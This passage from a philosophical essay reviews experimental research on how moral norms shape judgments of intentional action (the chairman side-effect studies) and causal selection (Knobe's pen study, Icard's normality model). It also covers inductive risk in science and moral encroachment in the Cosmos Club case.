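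But someone who agrees with a long statement may not agree with every part of it. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined acting intentionally or not with deserving blame or not. As their first choice, 52 percent picked the statement that he acted intentionally and deserves blame, and 21 percent picked the statement that he did not act intentionally but deserves blame. Participants could condemn him equally clearly with either statement, so they had no need to prefer the first unless they thought it was a better description.

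In their third study, 54 people first rated whether the chairman was responsible and deserved blame, and then whether he harmed the environment intentionally. If Lindauer and Southwood were right, many should have agreed with the first and then, having already expressed their disapproval, disagreed with the second, but none did.

In the second study, Sytsma and colleagues showed 50 people the four statements together and asked how far they agreed with each. Strangely, exactly half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserves blame, and that he did *not* harm it intentionally but deserves blame. They may have read "but" as adding emphasis, as if to say that he didn't *just* do it intentionally, he did it knowingly and is to blame. Or they may have switched between the two readings of "intentionally" that Nichols and Ulatowski proposed, since "He didn't do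 it intentionally, but he knew" naturally suggests only that he wasn't aiming at it. Sytsma and colleagues disagree among themselves about how plausible the first explanation is, and they leave the question open.

These studies make it unlikely that conversational pressure explains much of the effect. They also show that the rest of a sentence can change how people understand the word "intentionally", so agreeing with a sentence that contains it is not always good evidence of what a person thinks about the chairman.

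### Costs, values and violated norms

Several researchers have looked for a difference between the stories that would make the asymmetry unsurprising. According to Machery's *trade-off hypothesis*, people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to make a profit, and they consider such costs intentional. The help is not a cost, so they don't consider it intentional. The hypothesis fits the smoothie case, which Machery designed to test it. If it is the whole explanation, morality affects these judgments only because moral harms are one kind of cost, and its influence is harmless.

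It is unclear, though, who has to regard the side effect as a cost. In a story by Knobe and Gabriel Mendlow, a terrorist defuses a bomb to save his son, although this will also save many Americans whom he would like to see dead. He clearly regards saving them as a cost, yet when Cova used the story in a 2013 study, only 23 percent of participants said that he saved them intentionally. In Ron Mallon's counterexample, a terrorist's attack on Americans also harms some Australians in one version and helps some orphans in the other, and he welcomes the side effect in both. People said that he harmed the Australians intentionally but that he did not help the orphans intentionally, even though neither was a cost to him. Machery could reply that the participants, rather than the terrorist, must regard the side effect as a cost. But participants probably count the harm to the Australians as a cost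 because they think it is bad, so moral judgment would again be part of the explanation.

Chandra Sripada explains the effect by the agent's deeper values, as distinct from his passing desires. A person can be hostile to unions, for example, without wanting to harm any particular union today. When the chairman says that he doesn't care at all about the environment, people conclude that he holds it in contempt. Harming the environment fits that attitude and helping it doesn't, so they call only the harm intentional. On this account, the chairman's mind can be the same in both stories, and participants' own moral views are not involved. His declared indifference is therefore no objection to the account, because people infer his values from that declaration.

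Sripada (2011), in *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect*, tested this with 450 people and three versions of the chairman story. In each, a new program will either help a neighboring organization called Beta or force it to close. Depending on the version, Beta is a charity that cleans up parks and streams, a chemical company that pollutes them, or a clinic that performs late-term abortions. Participants rated whether the chairman acted intentionally and how bad the outcome was, on scales from −3 to 3.

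| What Beta is | Harmed it intentionally | Helped it intentionally | Badness of the harm | Badness of the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charity | 1.11 | −1.91 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| A polluting chemical company | 0.60 | −1.37 | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| An abortion clinic | 0.53 | −1.60 | 0.60 | −0.24 |

Participants thought that harming the chemical company was, on balance, slightly good, but they still said that when the chairman harmed it he did so intentionally, and that when he helped it he did not. This counts against the view that the badness of the outcome explains these judgments, and against Alicke's account, on which people should be reluctant to say that a man they blame did something good intentionally. Participants' own opinions of the abortion clinic varied widely but did not predict what attitude toward it they attributed to the chairman.

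The result is less clearly a problem for Knobe's account. Even people who are glad to see a polluter close may expect a businessman to feel some reluctance about destroying his neighbor's company, so the default would still be slightly "against". Sripada thinks that any norm about harming such a company must be weak, and that this also limits Uttich and Lombrozo's explanation. The gap between harming and helping was about 2 points for the chemical company and 3 for the charity. He therefore suggests that a clear norm adds something, but that most of the effect comes from what the chairman's own words reveal.

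Sripada found that the values people attributed to the chairman explained between 41 and 62 percent of the variation in their answers about intention, depending on the story. But people might attribute hostile values to him *because* they think he did the harm intentionally, and this kind of statistical analysis can't exclude that. In *Normative Judgments, 'Deep Self' Judgments, and Intentional Action*, Shepard reanalyzed an earlier study by Sripada and Sara Konrath. After correcting what he considers statistical problems, he found that moral judgments still made a difference after controlling for judgments about the chairman's character. Cova and Naar's *Testing Sripada's Deep Self Model* reports new experiments in which the account's predictions were false. Mallon's terrorist case is also hard for Sripada's account to explain, because helping the orphans fits the terrorist's values just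 as well as harming the Australians does.

In *Norms and the Knobe effect*, Richard Holton (2010) argues that knowingly breaking a norm is enough to break it intentionally, but that following a norm intentionally requires being guided by it. Suppose two drivers are on a road with a limit of 50. One knows the limit and drives at 70 because she is late. She has broken the law intentionally, even though she doesn't care about it either way. The other drives at 45 because he is stuck behind a tractor. He knows he is within the limit, but he hasn't obeyed it intentionally, because he would have driven at 70 on a clear road. Likewise, the chairman intentionally breaks a norm when he knowingly causes harm, but he doesn't intentionally follow one when he helps, because he isn't guided by it. People's answers about harming and helping follow this difference.

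Holton's explanation also fits Knobe's story about the Nazi law. The head of the company could violate the law intentionally by knowingly breaking it for profit, but he could obey it intentionally only by letting it guide him. If the explanation is right, the asymmetry is no more of a mistake than the one between the two drivers. The influence is constitutive, and moral norms are just one kind of norm that can produce it. The smoothie case is again a difficulty, because no norm forbids paying an extra dollar. The city planner is another, because he knows that he is putting people out of work. Holton could answer that the norm only forbids doing so without a good reason, and that the planner had one. But then people would have to judge whether his reason was good enough before they could say whether he acted intentionally, which gives moral judgment a larger role than the speeding example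 suggests.

### Where the evidence points

The evidence is strongest against conversational pressure as the main explanation. Blame is also unlikely to be the main explanation for the chairman stories, but it is harder to exclude because a quick moral reaction is difficult to measure separately from a considered verdict. There is good evidence that people's conclusions about the chairman's desires and values affect their answers. There is also good evidence that these conclusions don't explain the whole effect, since a gap remains after researchers match the desires that people attribute to him. A standard that depends on what people expect of the agent explains the remaining gap better than the alternatives, and it also covers the case of the regretful planner.

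An explanation that applies only to "intentionally" also leaves a lot unexplained, because norm violations affect judgments about freedom, causation and happiness as well. In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips (2022) replicated and extended twelve studies of such effects in two large experiments. They note that researchers still disagree about whether what matters is the violation itself or the agent's state of mind when he commits it. Knobe hopes to explain many of these effects together, in terms of the alternatives that people compare with what happened.

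So most people who give the usual answers about the chairman are probably not making a mistake. If they are applying a standard that belongs to the concept, the influence of their moral views is constitutive. If they are inferring his character from what he was willing to do, the influence is evidential, though they may be inferring too much, since he had already said that he didn't care. When Sripada and Konrath showed participants both stories and asked why the answers differ, the participants overwhelmingly mentioned moral considerations, such as the badness of the harm. This is some evidence that they would endorse the influence, though people are often wrong about why they answered as they did.

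The answer could still be a mistake in a setting that uses a different concept. If a statute defines an intentional result as one the defendant aimed at, a juror who has read the definition should not find that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, whatever the word means outside the courtroom.

The explanations are more compatible than they seem, because different people may reach the same answer in different ways. When Nichols and Ulatowski asked participants to explain their answers, those who said that the chairman acted intentionally tended to mention what he knew, and those who denied it tended to mention what he was trying to do. That could mean that people have different concepts of intentional action, or that most people understand "intentionally" in both senses and the story makes one more natural. Personality might also affect people's answers. *Individual Differences,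 Judgment Biases, and Theory-of-Mind* reports that extraversion accounted for some of the variation, although Schmidt-Petri and colleagues detected no effect of personality in their German sample.

Almost all of these experiments compare averages between groups, and an average can't show how any one person reached an answer. Suppose three people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The first thinks anyone should be at least reluctant to do such damage, and he wasn't. The second has concluded that he despises the natural world. The third is furious with him and would have agreed to almost anything that made him look worse. If they learn that he has spent years quietly restoring wetlands with his own money, the second person has a good reason to reconsider. The first has a reason only if the news suggests that he was more reluctant than he sounded. The third may also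 reconsider, but only because they are less angry.

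## Norms and the choice of a cause

Most outcomes have many causes, and when people pick out one of them as *the* cause, they tend to choose something that broke a norm. They do this even though causation seems to depend only on what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The chairman's state of mind, for example, at least partly determines whether he harmed the environment intentionally, but it seems irrelevant to whether his program caused the harm.

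In 2008, Knobe and Ben Fraser demonstrated this with a story about pens. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them, despite her repeated emails. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that one of the two had caused the problem. *Cause and Norm* reports an average of 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

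Professors and assistants both usually take the pens, so people can't have picked out the professor just because he did something unusual. In a later study that Knobe cites, Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby told participants that professors always take the pens and assistants never do. On the whole, participants still said that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. Knobe also cites a finding that people who oppose abortion are more inclined than supporters of abortion rights to call seeking an abortion a cause of what followed.

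### Structure and selection

If either the professor or the assistant had left the pens alone, the receptionist would have had one. Facts like this, about what would have happened if something had been different, make up the *causal structure* of a situation. The professor and the assistant have the same role in the causal structure of the pen story. *Causal selection* is the further step of calling one factor the cause and not the others, as when people say that a spark caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen.

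Many philosophers have thought selection unimportant. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions that produced the effect, and David Lewis declined to discuss what he called "principles of invidious discrimination" between causes. Hitchcock and Knobe agree with them about causal structure, and knowing that structure is enough to predict what will happen and what would follow from any change. They argue that people still need selection because it directs attention to the factor they would do best to change.

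The department could prevent the next shortage by stopping either the professor or the assistant from taking pens, but only stopping the professor would correct something that was already going wrong.

Hitchcock and Knobe give a different reason for focusing on unusual events, which is that correcting them tends to be a better remedy than changing something normal. Suppose a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer thinks nobody should use the word "and" more than three times a page. The author could remove "and" from all future papers, but hardly any other reviewer would care. Finding a reviewer with ordinary views will work again. Similarly, if a machine has a misplaced part, putting that part back is safer than moving another to compensate, because the rest of the machine depends on the original design.

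The argument also applies to good outcomes. In one of their experiments, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs as usual, the doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Participants agreed more strongly that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9 on average) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). A hospital that wanted more recoveries like this one would have to persuade its doctors, since the pharmacists already sign.

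Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that the cause people select usually points toward a good remedy, and there are exceptions. Suppose a hospital stores two drugs in nearly identical vials, and a nurse who skips the required second check of the label gives a patient the wrong one. Most people would probably call the nurse's mistake the cause, because only the nurse broke a rule. But changing the labels might well save more patients than reminding nurses again to read them.

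### A model of the choice

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose a way to calculate how strongly people will regard something as a cause. Their model applies to an event C that occurred together with another event A and was followed by some outcome. P(C) is the probability that a person who thinks about the situation will imagine C happening. It is higher the more normal C is, and normality here combines how common something is with how far it conforms to prescriptive norms. The calculation has four steps:

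1. Imagine a scenario in which C happens, with probability P(C), or one in which it doesn't, with probability 1 − P(C).
2. If C doesn't happen in the scenario, leave A as it actually was and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether C was *necessary*.
3. If C does happen, imagine A afresh, so that it happens with probability P(A), and check whether the outcome occurs. This tests whether C was *sufficient*, even if other things had gone differently.
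4. Repeat this many times. The strength of C as a cause is the proportion of scenarios that pass their test.

In the pen story, the outcome needs both events. Every scenario without C passes, because the outcome never occurs without it. A scenario with C passes only if A happens too, so a proportion P(A) of them pass. The strength of C is therefore

(1 − P(C)) + P(C)P(A).

If either event alone is enough for the outcome, removing C does not change it, because A is still there. The scenarios that pass are exactly those with C, so the strength of C is P(C).

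The table gives the results when a normal event has a probability of 0.9 and an abnormal one 0.1.

| C | A | Strength of C if both are needed | Strength of C if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Normal | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 0.19 | 0.90 |

With these numbers, the professor's strength as a cause is 0.99 and the assistant's is 0.19. If the rules had allowed both of them to take pens, each would have scored 0.91. So in the model, the gap between them comes mostly from a fall in the assistant's score. When people imagine the assistant taking a pen, which the rules allow, they tend to imagine the professor following the rule and not taking one, so there is no shortage.

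Older measures of causal strength do not produce this pattern. One subtracts the probability of the outcome without C from its probability with C. In the pen case, the difference is P(A), which stays the same whether or not C breaks a norm, so this measure can't explain why people are less inclined to call the professor a cause when he has permission.

### Testing the predictions

Some of the evidence for the model predates it. In one version of a game that Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues used in experiments published in 2015, a player called Alex wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number. The coin lands heads, the dice come up 12, and Alex wins. People gave the coin less credit when Alex had needed more than 11 than when he had needed more than 2. In another version, where either the coin or the dice would have been enough, the number he needed made no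 difference to the coin's rating. The researchers found the same pattern with a prescriptive norm, in a story where Suzy and Billy are in a room and a motion detector goes off. People thought Suzy was less of a cause if Billy was breaking a rule by being there, but only if the detector needed two people to set it off.

Icard and colleagues designed the model to fit these results, so its success with them is weak support. They therefore tested something that they believed nobody had predicted before. When either event is enough, the strength of C is P(C), so breaking a norm should make a person seem *less* of a cause. Each participant read one version of a story in which Billy either did or did not break a prescriptive norm, and the outcome needed either both Billy and Suzy or just one of them. There were four such stories, about events such as a bridge collapse and a motion detector going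 off. A second experiment used statistical norms, with new stories and new participants. After excluding people who failed questions about the story, Icard and colleagues had 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for whether the event that varied was a cause:

| Kind of norm | What the outcome needed | Norm broken | Norm kept |
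|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both events | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Either event | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either event | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but their sizes fit less well. According to the formulas, a change in P(C) has its full effect on the strength of C when either event is enough, but the effect is multiplied by 1 − P(A) when both are needed. Breaking a norm should therefore lower the rating when either event is enough by at least as much as it raises the rating when both are needed. With prescriptive norms, however, the fall was only 0.93 points and the rise was 2.24. Ratings need not increase in proportion to strength, and Icard and colleagues predicted only the directions. But the mismatch was much smaller for statistical norms, where there is little to blame anyone for. We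 would expect this if blame raised Billy's rating whenever he did wrong, and Icard and colleagues accept that blame may play a role alongside the process they describe.

The model also predicts how two norm violations interact. In the table of strengths, when both events are needed, C's breaking a norm raises its strength by only 0.08 if A is normal, but by 0.72 if A is abnormal. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of interaction in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, with 1,000 participants for moral norms and 3,000 for norms of proper functioning, and found it for both.

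None of these experiments shows that people run through imagined scenarios. Icard and colleagues say they did not test this directly, and the formulas would work equally well if P(C) were just a measure of how normal C is.

### Does "cause" mean "is responsible for"?

Participants in the pen experiment may have taken the question "Did the professor cause the problem?" to ask whether he was accountable for it. If so, their view of the causes could be free of moral influence. In *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*, Samland and Waldmann compare this explanation, on which the question is ambiguous, with two others. One is that people think about alternatives to abnormal events. The other is Alicke's account, on which people exaggerate the causal role of someone they want to blame.

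*Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions in Contexts of Norm Violations* reports an experiment that supports the idea of ambiguity. Participants learned what caused what from a series of trials, which put more emphasis on the causal mechanism than before, and norms no longer influenced their judgments. Danks, Rose and Machery also found types of causal thinking that moral considerations don't seem to affect. But defenders of the model can accept such results if the tasks made people think about causal structure, since these defenders hold that norms influence only the selection of a cause.

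Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, go further than Samland and Waldmann. They think the ordinary concept of a cause is partly normative when people apply it to a person, so saying that the professor caused the problem is close to saying that he is responsible for it. The influence of norms would then be constitutive, and people would be using the word correctly.

Sytsma and colleagues tested two kinds of statistical norm, what is usual for a group and what is usual for the person acting. If "cause" is about responsibility, what other people do should hardly matter, because "everybody does it" is a poor excuse. The person's own habits should matter, because someone who jaywalks every day does more to bring about an eventual accident than someone who does it once. In six studies with versions of the pen story, Sytsma and colleagues found both patterns. When Professor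 Smith rarely took pens but broke the rules by taking them, and an assistant called John took them habitually and with permission, people were more inclined to say that John caused the problem.

The effect of habit persisted after Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to remove the delay before the shortage, during which participants might have assumed that John took more pens. This is a problem for the formula, which predicts that a habitual act should seem less of a cause when both acts are needed, because it is more normal, at least statistically. Hitchcock and Knobe's more general argument fits the result better, because a habit is often more useful to change than a single lapse.

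The responsibility view also has difficulties. Hitchcock and Knobe described a machine that short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, where only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Among 3,422 participants, the average rating as a cause was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black one, and the 327 philosophers in the group showed the same pattern. Nobody holds a wire morally responsible, so Sytsma and colleagues, who limit their claim to people, need a separate explanation for this result. When either Billy's act or Suzy's was enough to produce an outcome, the view would also have to say that Billy seems less responsible for it because he broke a rule, and it is hard to see why he would. Alicke's account faces the same difficulty, since wanting to blame Billy should never make him seem less of a cause.

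What the person knew matters too. People do not treat someone who unknowingly breaks a norm as more of a cause than someone who keeps it. This fits the responsibility view, since ignorance often excuses. But Kirfel and Phillips's explanation is that an unknowing violation doesn't strike people as abnormal, so it doesn't lead them to imagine the alternative.

### Rules that have nothing to do with the outcome

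The newest evidence favors the view that norms bias people's choice of a cause. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) opens with a case in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles Lauren, who is walking ahead of him. She steps into his path and they collide. Most people say the cat caused the accident, but if a rule forbids rollerblading there, most say Mark did.

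That rule is relevant, since it may exist to prevent collisions. Güver and Kneer also tested rules that have no bearing on the outcome. A rule that rollerbladers must wear helmets is sensible, but a helmet on Mark's head would not have protected Lauren. A rule that people may rollerblade on the footpath unless they are wearing a gray shirt is silly. In five preregistered experiments with 2,688 participants, people rated agents who broke irrelevant or silly rules as more of a cause. Differences in what participants thought the agent knew, wanted or should have foreseen did not explain this.

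These results are hard to reconcile with the responsibility view, because breaking a silly rule does not make anyone more responsible for a collision. Samland and Waldmann's account can accommodate them, since people who take the question to be about accountability may judge it badly. Güver and Kneer argue that the results also count against explanations based on the alternatives people imagine. People who imagine Mark in a blue shirt should see that he would still hit Lauren, so the violation made no difference.

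This last argument is less secure. Mark could also have obeyed the rule about gray shirts by staying off the footpath, which would have prevented the collision. If people imagine that alternative, the model predicts that he will seem more of a cause. But this would do little to justify their answers, because a pointless rule gives us no reason to focus on Mark instead of the cat, and stopping people in gray shirts from rollerblading would be a useless way to prevent accidents.

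No single account fits all of this evidence. Blame does not explain the results with wires, or why breaking a rule can make someone seem less of a cause. The model does not explain the effect of a person's own habits. People probably select causes partly by imagining more normal alternatives, and judgments of responsibility or blame probably also affect their answers when the candidate cause is a person. If so, the influence of a relevant norm is often proper, either as selective influence or as part of what "cause" means, while the influence of a silly norm looks like distortion.

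### Relevant alternatives

Phillips, Luguri and Knobe propose that the choice of a cause is one instance of a much wider pattern. Many judgments involve comparing what someone did with what could have happened instead. Moral judgment affects which alternatives seem relevant, and so affects the result of the comparison.

For example, when the captain in the storm throws his wife overboard, people think it relevant that he could have refrained, so they are reluctant to say that the storm forced him. They think of that alternative less readily when he throws cargo overboard. The account also applies to an experiment that Knobe describes, in which a doctor disconnects an unconscious, dying man from a respirator. People tended to say that the doctor *allowed* the man's life to end if he did this to let the man die with dignity, but that he *ended* it if he did it because he thought the man was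 wasting his time. The bad motive presumably makes it seem more relevant that he could have left the respirator on. In the chairman's case, people think it relevant that he could have avoided harming the environment, but not that he could have avoided helping it.

Phillips and his coauthors asked participants to rate how relevant such alternatives were. Moral judgments affected these ratings, and the ratings statistically accounted for some of morality's effect on the other answers. This alone is weak evidence, because calling an alternative relevant may be just another way of saying that the person should have chosen it. But the researchers also changed the relevance of the alternatives directly, and people's judgments about freedom, causation, intention and the difference between doing and allowing changed with it.

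The account is attractive because it covers so many effects, but it is less specific than the model for causes. To predict an answer, we need to know what people do with an alternative once it comes to mind. Icard and colleagues specify this for causes, but for "intentionally" the comparison would have to work in some other way, perhaps through the default attitude that Knobe describes.

### What norms cannot change

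If moral judgment only affects which alternatives people consider, it should not change their beliefs about causal structure. People ought to respect this limit, whether or not they always do. The assistant was allowed to take a pen, but if she had left it on the desk, the receptionist could have written down the message. Someone who denied this because the assistant had done nothing wrong would be making a factual mistake. So would someone who thought the professor had used up more pens than the assistant because the professor broke a rule, since each of them took one.

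Similarly, people who disagree morally about abortion may pick different causes for an event that followed an abortion, but their moral views give them no reason to disagree about what would have happened without the abortion.

A norm can still be evidence about how a system works. If a company forbids its staff to log in from upstairs terminals, the ban is some reason to suspect that logging in from them can crash the system, because companies usually have a reason for such rules. This influence is evidential, so it disappears once someone knows how the system works. A ban on gray shirts would provide even less evidence about collisions.

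An accident report on the patient who received the wrong drug may therefore name the nurse's mistake as the cause, whether a hospital manager or a language model writes it. But if a reader asks whether different labels would have prevented the death, the answer must not depend on how careless the nurse was to skip the second look.

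## Moral stakes and how much evidence is enough

A hospital can seldom be certain whether different labels would have prevented a death. It still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify relabeling every vial, and that decision depends on the consequences of a mistake. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Philosophers disagree about whether weighing this risk is part of finding out the facts or comes afterward.

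Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as scientists, not just as members of society. Others had argued that values enter science because scientists choose which problems to study. Critics replied that this choice comes before the scientific work begins, and Rudner agreed that the older arguments were too weak. His own argument starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the scientific work itself. He reasoned that because the evidence is never complete, scientists must decide how much is enough, given how serious a mistake would be.

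To show that the standard of evidence depends on what is at stake, Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would demand much stronger evidence about the drug. He also wonders how probable the Manhattan Project scientists required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

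### Calculating the threshold

A short calculation shows how much confidence a given cost of error demands. Let p be a person's credence in a hypothesis, F the cost of accepting it if it is false, and M the cost of missing it, that is, of not accepting it if it is true. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of accepting the hypothesis is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of not accepting it is pM. Accepting is better when

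(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) gives an example that fits this formula. A skater is four times as confident that the ice on a lake will hold as that it will break, so her credence that it will hold is 0.8. If getting wet is exactly as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, F equals M and she should skate. The table adds two cases in which falling in is worse, with the loss from a missed afternoon set at 1.

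| F to M | Threshold | Expected cost of skating | Expected cost of staying off | Better choice at a credence of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Skate |
| 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Stay off |
| 19 to 1 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.8 | Stay off |

The skater's credence is the same in every row. Being a poor swimmer makes falling in more dangerous for her but doesn't affect how thick the ice is.

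The threshold can also be very low. If staying in a burning building is nine times as bad as leaving one that isn't on fire, the threshold is 0.1, so someone who is 20 percent confident that there is a fire should leave. It would be odd to say they should also *believe* there is a fire. The formula gives the threshold for acting on a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the same costs affect what people should believe.

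### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey rejects the premise that a scientist's job is to accept and reject hypotheses. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that could go to children or to pet monkeys. Suppose tests make it 99 percent probable that the batch contains no active virus. For a veterinarian, using a batch with active virus might be 19 times as bad as discarding a good one, so the probability that the batch is good would need to be at least 95 percent. For a physician it might be 9,999 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 99.99 percent. The veterinarian should then use the batch and the physician should not.

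A scientist who accepted or rejected the hypothesis on behalf of both would therefore give one of them bad advice. Always applying the strictest standard would not help, because the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. The problem is worse for a law of nature, which bears on many different decisions. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act.

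Rudner had anticipated this suggestion. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and so has made a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. Another difficulty is that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without saying how probable they are.

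Jeffrey's reply works for a scientist's own state of mind. The skater can be 80 percent confident without first accepting a claim about how confident she is. But publishing a number is an act that can have bad consequences. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. For example, an adviser whose confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9 may have to choose between "likely" and "very likely", and either could mislead someone.

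### Borderline tumors

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also have to accept uncertain claims long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Other pathologists examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990, and each evaluation produced different tumor counts. In 1990, the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote.

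If a pathologist classifies every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it is, and if she classifies them all as cancerous, it will probably look more dangerous. These choices can affect the law. The 1990 evaluation led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would help if it spread their mistakes evenly across the groups. But most of the borderline growths were at the two higher doses, where the livers also showed signs of acute poisoning that revealed the dose.

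Interpreting the results involved another uncertain choice. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than those given none. This might mean that the dose was safe, or that 50 rats were too few to reveal a small increase, such as one percentage point. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

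Douglas argues that the scientists who make these choices must consider the consequences of error, because officials can't weigh risks they never hear about. She distinguishes two roles for values. In a *direct role*, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent. In an *indirect role*, it only helps determine whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of error. Values may play a direct role when scientists choose a topic, rule out unethical methods or decide how to use their results. When they decide what a slide shows, values should play only an indirect role, because wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to think that it is. Her restriction therefore agrees with the epistemic claim that an outcome's goodness or badness is not by itself evidence.

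Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, finds the distinction ambiguous. It could be about how a value enters someone's reasoning, or about whether the consequences they consider are intended. It is also hard to apply in practice. A pathologist who fears for public health and one who hates chemical companies might classify the same growths as cancerous, and both might be unaware of what had influenced them.

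Douglas shows that data can contain value judgments that readers don't notice, but scientists could often reveal these judgments. For example, the pathologists could have reported how many growths were borderline. If they instead classified every borderline growth as cancerous to be safe, and a regulator then added a safety margin, the final rule would allow for the same uncertainty twice. Avoiding this is a good reason for scientists to follow Jeffrey's advice as far as they can, even if they can't follow it completely.

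### The guest at the Cosmos Club

Defenders of *moral encroachment* hold that moral considerations can affect whether a person is justified in believing something, as well as whether they should act on it. Their standard example is a real incident. The night before the historian John Hope Franklin was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of the club's few Black members, and nearly all the attendants were Black.

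Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* describes a similar club with 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. Of the 55 Black people in the building, 50 are staff, so the probability that any one of them is staff is 91 percent. Most people would believe it was going to rain if the forecast gave a 90 percent chance. The philosopher Tamar Gendler concluded from such cases that, in a society shaped by racism, a person may be unable to respect the evidence fully without forming racist beliefs.

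Defenders of moral encroachment deny that there is a conflict, because they think that 91 percent is not enough to justify this belief. They give different reasons:

- Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In a place that has long excluded Black people, assuming that a Black man is staff demeans him, so it requires more evidence. A believer who ignores this is not justified, even if the man does turn out to be staff.
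- Sarah Moss says that people who reason from statistics about a group must keep in mind that an individual may be an exception. Failing to do so is both a moral and an epistemic mistake.
- Bolinger (2018), in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, focuses on accepting a claim, which involves no longer considering that it might be false. A person may do this only if being certain would not change what she should do. Relying on stereotypes also exposes the same people to the same mistakes repeatedly, which makes each mistake a more serious wrong.
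- Jamie Fritz argues by analogy with *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that practical costs can affect whether a belief is justified. Good arguments for that view have counterparts for moral costs.

The threshold formula explains part of what the woman did wrong without relying on any of these views. In Basu's example, the odds that a Black man at the club is staff are 10 to 1. Treating him as staff is therefore reasonable only if insulting a guest is less than ten times as bad as failing to recognize an attendant, which would delay her by perhaps a minute. She should look for someone else or ask politely.

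But the formula leaves out Basu's view that a true belief can also wrong someone, because F measures only how bad it is to accept something false. If the club had 5,000 Black staff and only 5 Black guests, the odds would be 1,000 to 1 and the formula might permit the assumption, but Basu says the moral objection remains however strong the statistics are.

Bolinger discusses two legal cases that raise a different problem. In one, 500 people watch an event but only 25 have paid, so there is a 95 percent chance that Alfred, one of the spectators, did not pay. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to hold Alfred liable on this evidence. In the other, a company that owns 90 percent of a town's buses should not be held liable for a bus accident on that basis alone. But if two companies ran equal numbers of buses, a witness who was 80 percent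 reliable could be enough. A probability threshold can't explain this difference, because the witness provides a lower probability and the harm of blaming the wrong company is presumably the same. Bolinger argues that the evidence must be of a kind that allows people to dismiss the other possibility, which even very strong statistics often don't.

### Objections and replies

Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends the view that only considerations such as evidence and truth determine whether a belief is justified. She points out that the woman at the Cosmos Club who took Franklin for an attendant ignored most of her evidence. Franklin was 80 years old, and the attendants wore uniforms, as he told her. Suppose that one attendant in a hundred is out of uniform and that no member wears one. If the odds that a man is staff start at 10 to 1, seeing him without a uniform should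 change them to 1 to 10, which lowers the probability from 91 percent to 9 percent. On this account, ordinary standards explain why the woman's belief was unjustified, without appeal to moral stakes.

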